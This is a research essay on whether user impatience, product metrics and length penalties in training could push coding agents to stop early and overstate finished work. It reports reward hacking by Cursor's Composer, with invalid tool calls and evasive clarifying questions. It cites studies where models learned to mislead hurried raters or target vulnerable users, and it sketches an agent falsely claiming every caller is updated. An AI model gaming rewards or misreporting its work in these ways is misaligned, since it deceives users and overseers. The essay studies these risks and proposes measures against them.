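Programmers can also vote between models in Copilot Arena, a code editor extension (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It suggests two ways to continue the code but shows neither until both are ready. The longer users waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. The developers responded by pairing fast models together more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

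In the first results, from late 2024, Chi and colleagues found that people did not necessarily prefer the faster models. Both suggestions appeared together, so people could hardly have chosen between them on speed. As on compar:IA, the shared delay seems to have affected whether people responded rather than which model won. But the link between waiting and acceptance in Copilot Arena comes from ordinary use, so slow suggestions may have differed from fast ones in other ways, and some may have arrived after the programmer had decided what to type.

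Cognition, the company behind the coding tools Windsurf and Devin, allowed speed to affect users' votes. Its Arena Mode gives the same request to two agents whose models the user cannot identify. According to Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, the user can vote for the first agent to finish if its work is good enough, without waiting for the other. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a situation where impatience could reward an agent for stopping early.

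Cognition gathered 40,000 votes in the first week, and several small, fast models did surprisingly well. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast both beat Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked higher at low reasoning effort than at high, and GPT-5.2 ranked higher at low than at medium. Differences in model size cannot explain these last two results, because each compares a model with itself. Cognition's product manager concluded that "the people want speed".

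Users may have wanted speed only when they gave up little quality to get it. Cognition reports that for many tasks the first result was good enough or the slower one was not sufficiently better. It did not publish how often users voted before the second agent had finished, or check whether the winning agents had completed the work. Cognition also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells its own fast model, SWE-1.5, which beat Claude Haiku in the early ranking.

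The later results make speed look less decisive. Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 first in the final ratings as of 30 June 2026, with 1,098 points. GPT-5.3-Codex Spark and Grok Code Fast 1, both built for speed, came last with 914 and 911. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus would be expected to beat Grok in about 75% of their contests. Haiku and GPT-5.2 ended almost level. Still, the ranking does not separate speed from quality, and Cognition said the highest-ranked models in the early results did well on both.

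Letting users vote early could make unfinished work harder to notice. Suppose one agent finishes first after updating eight of the twelve callers, while another is still working on all twelve. A programmer who waits for both may see that the second agent changed files that the first did not touch. If she votes for the first agent as soon as it reports that it is done, she misses that clue, and her vote rewards the incomplete work as well as the time saved.

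Other parts of the design give her reasons to be careful. The answer she chooses replaces the other and becomes the starting point for her next request, so any mistakes in it carry over. Cognition's *Windsurf Wave 14* explains that users can also keep working with both agents before choosing, sending them either the same messages or different ones. Doing so would give her more time to notice that four callers are missing. Cognition would need to let the slower agents finish and then check both sets of changes to find out how often early votes reward incomplete work.

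### Waiting for an agent to work

Before agents took on longer tasks, waiting was a small part of a programmer's day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) examined screen recordings of developers working on 44 software issues with AI tools and found that they spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, while another reported waits of a couple of minutes for larger changes.

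More recent agents often work for minutes at a time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, then observed 16 others as they built small web applications or made videos. In the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs, for example answering messages, reading email or looking at lunch menus.

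The interviews show why waiting is still a burden when people do something else. People could not predict how long a run would take, and one said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Those who switched to another task often lost their concentration or stayed away longer than they intended. Those who watched the agent often felt they were wasting time.

This complicates the earlier assumption that users who do other work have little reason to be impatient. A minute or two may be too short to start anything useful, while half an hour gives the programmer time for another task. Each minute of waiting could therefore waste more of the programmer's time in a short run than in a long one, which would weaken the reward for cutting a long task short. Pu and colleagues did not test this, because they did not vary the length of the wait or measure its effect on ratings.

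Waiting may also affect whether users notice unfinished work. Ten of the 12 people interviewed said they often watched their agents for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the record of the agent's activity hard to follow. A participant without a technical background could not evaluate it at all and said "I basically trust it".

Pu and colleagues tested a side panel, called Sidecar, that pointed out the agent's decisions and let users ask about them while it worked. With the panel, participants left the tab during only 7 of 63 waits, and some noticed choices that their instructions had left open. Participants also reported a higher mental workload. The researchers did not plant gaps in the agent's work, so the experiment does not show whether people would have caught an agent that skipped part of the job.

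A long wait could make users more impatient. It could also make them less able to judge the result if they stop watching and later read only the final report, or it could give them more time to spot a mistake. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the wait and the completeness of the work independently, while giving users the same final report. If users then rated fast, incomplete work higher than slow, complete work, that would be direct evidence that their reactions can reward early stopping.

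## What companies' metrics and product decisions reveal

When a company changes how long its model thinks, speed, quality and computing cost all change together, so its decisions make poor experiments. They can still provide evidence on whether users' reactions to waiting reach the people who tune the product, the third link in the chain. In December 2025, OpenAI moved free ChatGPT users from slower models to a faster one. In April 2026, Anthropic restored a slower default in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, after nearly five weeks with a faster one.

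### OpenAI's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each question either to a fast, cheap model or to a reasoning model, which thinks at length before it answers. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

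On 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-price plan. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they picked reasoning from a menu. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that the aim was "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that, according to user feedback, these users preferred the standard chat experience.

An unnamed person familiar with the matter gave WIRED another explanation. This person said the router had reduced daily active users, a key measure of success at OpenAI, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The claim rests on this one source and comes without a figure for the drop.

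Slow answers could plausibly reduce ChatGPT's daily users even if few people reacted to them. If the router exposed an extra 6% of free users to slow answers, and one in twenty of them gave up on ChatGPT, daily users would fall by 0.3%, or 300,000 for every 100 million. On compar:IA, however, slow answers reduced follow-up questions but had no reliable effect on return visits.

Cost is the obvious alternative explanation, since reasoning models are more expensive to run and free users pay nothing. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits that explanation, but subscribers may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait for answers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free and Go users, along with a "Think" button for harder questions. This doesn't settle whether cost was the reason either, because the button costs OpenAI little if few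 people use it.

OpenAI's later changes to thinking time are better evidence, because the company explained them itself. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February, based on testing. OpenAI wrote that it weighs speed against answer quality in its experiments, but it did not publish the weights or the results.

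The January update also shortened Extended, the setting for people who want more thought, by accident. OpenAI restored it 25 days later.

These decisions support the third link for chat. They provide less evidence about the fourth, because OpenAI describes them as changes to default settings. They provide no evidence about whether an agent would leave four of twelve callers unchanged.

### Claude Code's default effort

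Claude Code's users are mostly programmers with long tasks, and many pay for it. When Anthropic added Claude Opus 4.6 to the product in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface looked frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains why the company lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence with much less latency on most tasks. It also avoided occasional very long waits and made users' usage limits last longer. But users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector, and most users still kept medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored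 the higher default on 7 April, and the postmortem calls the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

The majority who kept the medium setting may have been content with it, or they may have ignored the notices, in which case they would have stayed on high just as readily. ChatGPT's free users seem to have accepted the default in the same way. Few used reasoning when they had to select it, and several times as many did when the router selected it for them. A company could learn what users prefer by assigning the default at random and comparing how many people switch away from each setting.

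Anthropic eventually gave more weight to the people who complained and set the higher default for everyone. But those people couldn't complain about gaps they hadn't noticed.

Saving computing power may also have played a part. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that medium was a sweet spot between intelligence and "latency/cost". *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, after several outages and tighter usage limits at peak hours. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. Patient users can also want less thinking, because it lets them do more before they reach their plan's usage limits.

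### Two further changes, and why the tests missed them

The postmortem attributes complaints that spring to two other changes. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing the model's old thinking from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them quicker and cheaper to resume. One commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that latency was "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug shows how an agent could leave part of a job unfinished without any incentive to do so. If the agent had noted the four remaining callers only in its thinking, the harness might have deleted the note.

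On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. It says they hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the instructions, so the 3% drop may not be due to the word limits alone.

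A length cap on the final response could also make reports less candid. An honest report on a small task fits within the cap, since "Eight callers are done. The four in the refunds code still need changing" is only 13 words. But after a long run that leaves dozens of items unfinished, the model has to choose what to leave out. Anthropic published the cap's effect on coding quality, but not its effect on whether the agent still disclosed unfinished work.

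Anthropic says that neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Some staff were using different builds from the public, and the thinking bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle. The 3% drop was hard to see. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 hard tasks through a year-old release of Claude Code that left extended thinking off by default. It passed 34, compared with 35 and 36 in the control runs, at 44% of the cost. On 45 tasks, a 3% drop is about one task, the same as the difference between the control runs. A company relying on a test of this size could therefore measure the savings precisely but miss the loss of quality.

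### One engineer's session logs

Unlike the postmortem, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) counts how often agents stopped early. It uses 6,852 Claude Code session files from one engineer's projects, covering 30 January to 1 April, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. Press reports credit a version published on GitHub to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

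The count comes from a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. This one searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and sent the agent back to work if it found one. It did this 173 times between 8 and 25 March, and the analysis gives a count of zero for the period before.

Only 18 of those cases were classified as premature stopping. Another 40 were requests for permission to continue, and 4 were excuses about the length of the session. In the largest group, 73 cases, the agent blamed a failure on something other than its own changes, and it may sometimes have been right. The figures are also rough, because the categories add up to 149 but the daily counts add up to 176. The script checked for blame first and stopped at the first phrase it matched, so the count of 18 could be too low.

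More importantly, in most of these cases the agent said it was stopping. The hook counted some forms of early stopping, but it would have missed false completion claims such as "All callers are updated, and the tests pass", which contains none of the phrases.

The zero before 8 March is weak evidence of a change. The engineer added each phrase after an incident, so the script could not have searched for all of them from the start. Searching the February logs for the same phrases would have given a fairer baseline. The workload also grew, from 1,498 requests to the model in February to 119,341 in March by the analysis's own count, partly because the engineer was running many more agents at once.

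Other figures cover the whole period, and they fell too early for the effort setting to be the main cause. From 30 January to 12 February, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit. This fell to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort, and to 2.0 after 8 March. The estimated length of the model's thinking had dropped by about two thirds by late February. Cherny objected that a display change had hidden the thinking in the logs, but that change reached these logs only in March. He also pointed to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think and became the default on 9 February.

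The new defaults may not explain the stop counts either. The analysis's author, noxa, wrote in the same Hacker News thread as bcherny that the problems occurred at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If so, neither new default applied to those sessions. The other two changes in the postmortem came too late, since the hook's count ended the day before the thinking bug and three weeks before the word limits. InfoQ judges that the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes Anthropic found, but the dates do not fit the stop counts.

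In the logs, one heavy user's agent appeared to become less thorough and need more pushing to continue. The logs are not enough to establish whether Anthropic's effort setting or impatient users caused this. Noxa suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load, which would make computing cost the explanation. Another programmer in the thread, koverstreet, had seen more "rush to completion" even at high effort and suspected the model's training.

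### What users pay for speed

Complaints come from whoever chooses to complain, whereas a price puts an amount on waiting. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list both offer faster service at a premium and delayed processing at a discount. These are the prices in dollars per million tokens, with input before output:

| Model | Delayed | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 40 | 16 / 80 |
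| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 / 10 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 / 25 | 10 / 50 | 20 / 100 |

Someone in a hurry pays four times as much per token as someone who can wait. Anthropic's fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same price ratios for that model: half price for the Batch and Flex tiers and double for fast mode.

These prices give a rough estimate of what a minute is worth to people who buy speed. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.50 at standard prices. Fast mode would add $0.50. If the model normally writes 50 tokens per second (my assumption), the output takes five minutes, and fast mode saves up to three of them. If it saves all three, the buyer pays about 17 cents per minute saved, or $10 an hour. That is cheap if the programmer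 would otherwise sit and watch, but poor value if they are doing something else while the model runs.

Users who buy fast mode want the same work sooner, which doesn't show that they would accept less of it. List prices also depend on what speed costs to supply. An older list, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, includes a fast mode at six times the standard price. The price has since fallen to twice the standard, which could be because speed became cheaper to supply or because the company wanted more buyers, so the change is weak evidence about whether users became more patient. Sales figures would be more informative, particularly the share of agent users who pay for speed when they can see the price.

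Patience is harder to observe. Anthropic's discount for delayed processing does not apply to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, so users there who are willing to wait until morning cannot save money by doing so.

Many users pay by subscription instead and never see a price per token. benvanik's analysis estimates that the engineer's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at pay-per-token prices, compared with $400 for the subscription. List prices differ from the provider's costs, and few people use an agent this heavily, but the gap suggests that a flat fee can give the provider a strong incentive to shorten runs.

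### What the metrics register when four callers are missing

Suppose the agent updates eight of the twelve callers and reports that it updated them all. The effect on each metric depends on whether the programmer notices:

| Metric | She notices the gap | She does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | No change if she repairs it the same day, a gain if she returns tomorrow to do so, a loss if she quits | No change |
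| Complaints | Perhaps one, which may blame the model in general | None |
| Effort setting | She may raise it | She has no reason to touch it |
| Spending per token | Higher, because she pays for the repair | Lower than for a complete run |

None of these metrics directly measures false completion claims. If the programmer doesn't notice that work is missing, a false claim looks the same as finished work in the first three rows and looks like efficiency in the last. But delay shows up in every run, so a company that bases decisions on these metrics could drift toward faster, less complete work without anyone deciding that unfinished work is acceptable.

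The analysis in benvanik proposes a closer measure, in which Anthropic would monitor all its users' messages for corrections such as "no, keep going" and "you're not done" and treat a sudden rise as a warning. This would count unfinished work that users notice, including many cases that never become formal complaints. But the count would also fall if users stopped checking the work, so Anthropic would still need to audit a sample of runs.

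## What training rewards: users' reactions and penalties for long runs

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tracks how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up message. The analysis of one engineer's Claude Code logs proposed a similar measure as a warning signal. But Cursor also turns users' reactions into training rewards, so its account is more direct evidence on the fourth link in the chain than a change to a product's default settings. Cursor deducts reward for long runs too, so its training could favour speed even if no user ever complained.

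### A new version every five hours

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) explain that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor also trains with reinforcement learning (RL) on real sessions.

Cursor releases a version of its coding model, Composer, and software in the editor records how users respond. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its private benchmark CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the reactions come from the same version that Cursor is updating, or nearly the same one.

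Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post gives no starting levels or margins of error, and doesn't specify whether latency was part of the reward or fell as a side effect. The impatience theory predicts a faster agent, but an agent would also be faster if it had learned to search the code more efficiently or if it did less of the work. Shorter runs also save Cursor money.

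The other two measures would not reliably distinguish an efficient agent from one that skips work. Suppose the agent correctly updates eight of the twelve callers. The programmer keeps all eight edits and can't reject the four it skipped. If Cursor measures the share of edits that users keep, skipping the hard edits can even raise the score. Say users keep 98% of edits to the eight easy callers and 80% of edits to the four in the refunds code. An agent that edits all twelve has 92% of its edits kept, compared with 98% for one that edits only the easy ones. Dissatisfied messages correct this only when users notice the missing edits.

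### How Composer gamed the reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example containing an invalid call, so those failures stayed out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as negative examples.

The other case is closer to unfinished work. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

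A reward built on user feedback did favour leaving work undone, at least for a time. Impatience is a poor explanation, because a question makes the user reply and then wait again. The cause was how Cursor scored missing edits. Composer also didn't claim to be finished when it stopped to ask a question. The same scoring fault could have rewarded an agent for skipping four callers without saying so, but Cursor does not report seeing that.

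Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". The clarifying questions fit this argument poorly, because the reward Cursor derived from users was encouraging them. Cursor discovered them by watching the edit rate.

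Alibaba's Qwen Team also trains coding agents on user feedback. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls users the most faithful judges of an agent's work because they know what they wanted. It also calls them relatively robust judges because they assess whether the work was useful to them. The team reports gains on five internal coding benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points. If users' reactions mostly expressed impatience, training on them would be unlikely to improve benchmark results this much. But the gains don't show whether the agents also became more honest about what they had left out.

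### Feedback that arrives too early

Most of Composer's interactions are short, so feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. By then the programmer may have run her tests and moved on. The missing currency in the refunds code might cause no trouble until someone issues a refund the following week.

Suppose users notice 10% of gaps within an hour and 60% within a month. With the rating model's 20% threshold, the reward would favour the incomplete run if calculated after an hour and the complete run if calculated after a month.

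In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how early feedback affects shopping assistants. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to advise customers who could not see the products' features. A larger model played the customer. It gave feedback on one version right after the conversation, and on the other after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirements.

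The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the assistants. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements:

| Assistant's training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

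A company that looked only at the first rating would have thought the assistants equally good. In one example from a related model, the assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. The experiment did not involve waiting, so asking for feedback too early was enough to reward false claims. This supports the second link in the chain but makes impatience less necessary as an explanation.

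Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and receive rarer but "crisper" feedback, because users will be judging a complete outcome. Such feedback would help if users waited to see whether the code worked before judging it. But a longer task produces more code to check, so users might notice a smaller share of the gaps.

Training on real users' feedback also protects less against exaggeration if the model can treat users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The simulated users were not programmers using coding agents, but the result gives less reason to expect that experts' ratings will keep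 a shared model honest with novices. An agent that could tell from a request that the user doesn't read code might learn to exaggerate only to such users.

### Raters with ten minutes to check

Impatient users may also spend less time checking, and so catch fewer false claims that a task is finished. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on something like a hurried person's approval.

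One of their tasks was programming. In a pilot study, people judging programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding a small coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, which had 34 tests on average. They then asked ten students with Python experience to judge programs the model wrote before and after training, with ten minutes for each program. The students did not supply the training reward, but their judgments agreed with the two-test reward almost as well as with one another's.

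The other task was answering questions about long passages. Here the reward came from models trained to predict human judgments, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
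| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although the model had barely improved at the task. People spent slightly longer on the newer programs, so they had not become lazier. But the code was harder to read, and the wrong programs could pass every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often and got better at the task.

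Two years on, the results for the questions look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, it learned to be persuasive. When they used a newer model and supplied the full text, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

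Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers also shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitated real people who have no time to check long texts. That defence fits a programmer who reads only the final report. It is less convincing for the shortened passages given to the model, because a coding agent can usually open the files it needs.

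The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, which is more relevant here, or the tests with people. They found that the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in real products. They question how large the effect is when developers use paid annotators' judgments.

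### Composer 2's penalty for long runs

A company can also build impatience into the reward itself. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted its next model to handle easy requests quickly while thinking longer about hard ones. It added this length penalty to the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The variable x measures effort as a weighted combination of the tokens the model writes in its thinking, tool calls and final message, the tokens that the tools return, the number of tool calls, and the number of turns. The settings k and q control the shape of the curve.

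With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Its slope, 1/√(1 + x), is the marginal cost, or roughly what one more unit of effort costs:

| Effort so far (x) | Total penalty | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

An extra unit of effort adds five times as much to the penalty at x = 3 as at x = 99. Cursor says it chose this shape because every additional bit of effort "is felt more acutely" on easy tasks than on long ones. So at least one company has fairly clearly trained a coding agent on its own assumption about users' impatience. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, may have done the same. It says it cares about completion speed because the real world is full of deadlines, and it trained its M2.5 model partly on a reward for estimated completion time.

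On long tasks, this penalty grows more slowly than a straight-line penalty would. A line that also reached 18 at x = 99 would add about 0.18 for every unit, which is more than the curve adds per unit once x passes 30. Early stopping probably matters most on long tasks with many similar items, where this penalty gives agents the least reason to stop.

It is also only a rough measure of latency. A ten-minute test suite that prints one line adds far less to x than an instant command that prints a thousand lines. An agent can lower x without skipping any work. Cursor found that such penalties helped the model learn to make several tool calls in parallel, which saves the user time.

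### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose passing the grader's tests earns 100 points and the penalty is in the same units. The agent has already spent x units of effort and could make one more check, which takes d units. Let p be the chance that this check leads to a repair that turns a fail into a pass. The check raises the expected reward only if

100p > C(x + d) − C(x),

where the right side is roughly d times the marginal cost. For a check that takes one unit, p must exceed about 0.5% at x = 3 and 0.1% at x = 99. A modest penalty therefore leaves plenty of reason to make checks that affect the grade.

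However, p is zero if the grader does not test what the agent is checking. Suppose the agent has updated eight callers at a total effort of 80, and the tests cover only those eight. If it stops there, it scores 100 − 16 = 84 points. If it spends another 20 units on the remaining four callers, the penalty rises to 18.1 and the score falls to 81.9. Without a length penalty, both runs would score 100, so even a tiny penalty makes the unfinished run score higher.

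Training changes a model's general habits; the model does not calculate this for every task. The habit of looking for the last few callers can survive if it raises the score often enough on other tasks. In this example, the habit loses 2.1 points per task and prevents a 100-point loss whenever the tests cover the remaining callers, so it raises the average score if the tests cover them in more than about 2% of tasks. This incentive weakens if agents can guess what a particular grader checks.

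The penalty for long runs explains why an agent might not mention unfinished work better than it explains why an agent might falsely claim to be finished. If the grader only runs tests, adding "The four in the refunds code still need changing" to the final message uses a few more tokens without raising the score. Adding "All callers are updated" wouldn't raise it either. For a false completion claim to score higher, part of the reward has to depend on the report. Composer 2's training includes rewards for communication, which could favour either honest reports or confident ones, depending on how Cursor scores them.

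Other developers have kept the agent's report out of the reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training in which the score comes only from a program that checks the agent's proofs, so the model "gains nothing by claiming" that its code has passed. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes a penalty for responses of more than 2,048 tokens. The last turn is exempt, so a full account of unfinished work there would not be penalised. Neither design rewards or penalises candour.

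Composer 2's training also penalises the agent for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. If the agent had listed all twelve callers, it would be penalised for stopping after eight, even if the tests didn't detect the omission. It could avoid the penalty by doing the work, but also by writing a vaguer list or no list at all. It might also mark the last four items as done without doing them, unless Cursor compares the list with the code.

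The effect of a small penalty also depends on the training algorithm. Many algorithms run the same task several times, subtract the group's average from each score, and divide the result by the spread of the scores. If all eight runs in a group pass the tests and one is slightly shorter than the rest, the division gives that run as large a boost as if it had been the only one to pass. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason, so small differences in length have only a small effect on training.

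### Penalising only the successful runs

If a length penalty also applies to failed runs, it can reward an agent for giving up. In the illustrative numbers for Composer 2, an agent that quits at x = 3 loses 2 points. An agent that continues to x = 99 loses 18 points but may earn 100, so continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 16%.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, avoid this problem. FrogNano is a small coding agent from Microsoft Research. A run that solves the task with n tokens of the model's own writing receives

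R = 1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N,

where N is a free allowance and α sets the size of the penalty. A failed run gets zero, whatever its length. With illustrative values of N = 10,000 and α = 0.1, a successful run of 20,000 tokens earns 0.93 and one of 40,000 earns 0.86. An agent that gives up early gets the same zero as one that fails after a long attempt, so it has no reason to fail quickly. There is a reason to finish before hitting a limit on time, turns or tokens, because a correct solution that the system had to cut off gets only 0.5.

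This design still penalizes the agent for work that the tests don't check. If updating the last four callers lengthens a successful run from 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, the reward drops by about 0.02. But Kim and colleagues discard any group in which all eight runs pass, so the penalty affects only tasks that the agent sometimes fails.

Kim and colleagues added the penalty in the third of five rounds of training because the agent's reasoning was getting longer and making further training expensive, not because users were impatient. The share of problems the agent solved on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth. Learning to stop was also an improvement in some cases. In a harness that the agent had not trained in, the original model ran into the turn limit on 31.6% of tasks, compared with 9.8% for the trained model, which also solved more problems.

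Kim and colleagues classed only 7% of FrogNano's failures as premature termination and 90.8% as gaps in reasoning. Failures after step 80 were the rarest. In almost all of these, the agent had acknowledged that its fix was incomplete but submitted it anyway, often after deciding that the task was too hard. The agent stopped early in these cases, but its final report may or may not have included the acknowledgement found in the transcript. Neither Cursor nor Kim and colleagues compare final reports from agents trained with and without the penalty, so neither account shows that the penalty causes false completion claims.

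Agents can also learn to quit early without a length penalty. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for passing a task's tests and 0 for failing them or running out of time. An agent that stops before making a minimum number of tool calls gets −0.1. The developers tuned that minimum to suppress runs that "give up" before checking the solution. An agent could presumably meet the minimum with pointless calls, but the rule makes quitting at once score lower than trying and failing. Training on short tasks may be another cause. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which it led agents to stop too soon even when they had room to continue.

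### The closest experiments so far

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the stopping rule. They trained a model called Arbiter to decide whether a program is correct. If Arbiter judges the program wrong, it must usually also supply an input that makes the program fail. It can run code to check for suspected errors before giving a verdict.

In one trial run, the reward depended only on the model's verdict on each program. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a model that always answered "wrong" would be right about 85% of the time without checking anything. During training, the average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to above 70%. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

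This run had no length penalty and no users. Checking could still lower the reward, because an agent does better by guessing if its checks lead to the right verdict less than 85% of the time. The result supports the rival explanation that weak graders can teach agents to skip checks even when nobody is in a hurry.

For the main training, the researchers gave a reward of only 0.05 for correctly calling a program wrong. Most of the reward, 0.75, required an input that broke the program. This training raised the share of wrong programs that the model could break from 40.6% to 62.7%. A grader for the twelve callers could similarly require the agent to hand over its search for callers, then rerun the search and check every result.

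Deng and colleagues also tried a length penalty, mainly to save computing time. It took 0.6 from a successful run if it was longer than three quarters of the best-scoring runs on the same problem, and only when at least a quarter of the runs had reached that top score. At first this helped, because fewer runs ran out of time. As training continued with the penalty always on, the typical run got shorter and the model found fewer faults:

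| Median length | Wrong programs broken |
|---|---|
| 17,200 tokens | 62.3% |
| 12,900 tokens | 59.1% |

The median number of turns fell from ten to seven over the same period. This suggests that even a penalty applied only to successful runs can discourage useful work. But the drop was small and was measured over time within one training run. The average reward also fell late in a separate run without length control, so the penalty may not account for all of the drop. To address the problem, the researchers switched the penalty on and off, so some phases of training did not penalize long attempts.

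These experiments measure how much an agent checks its work, but not whether it tells a user that unfinished work is complete. To test whether a length penalty leads to false completion claims, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without the penalty, on tasks where the tests cover only part of the request, and compare its final reports with the code.

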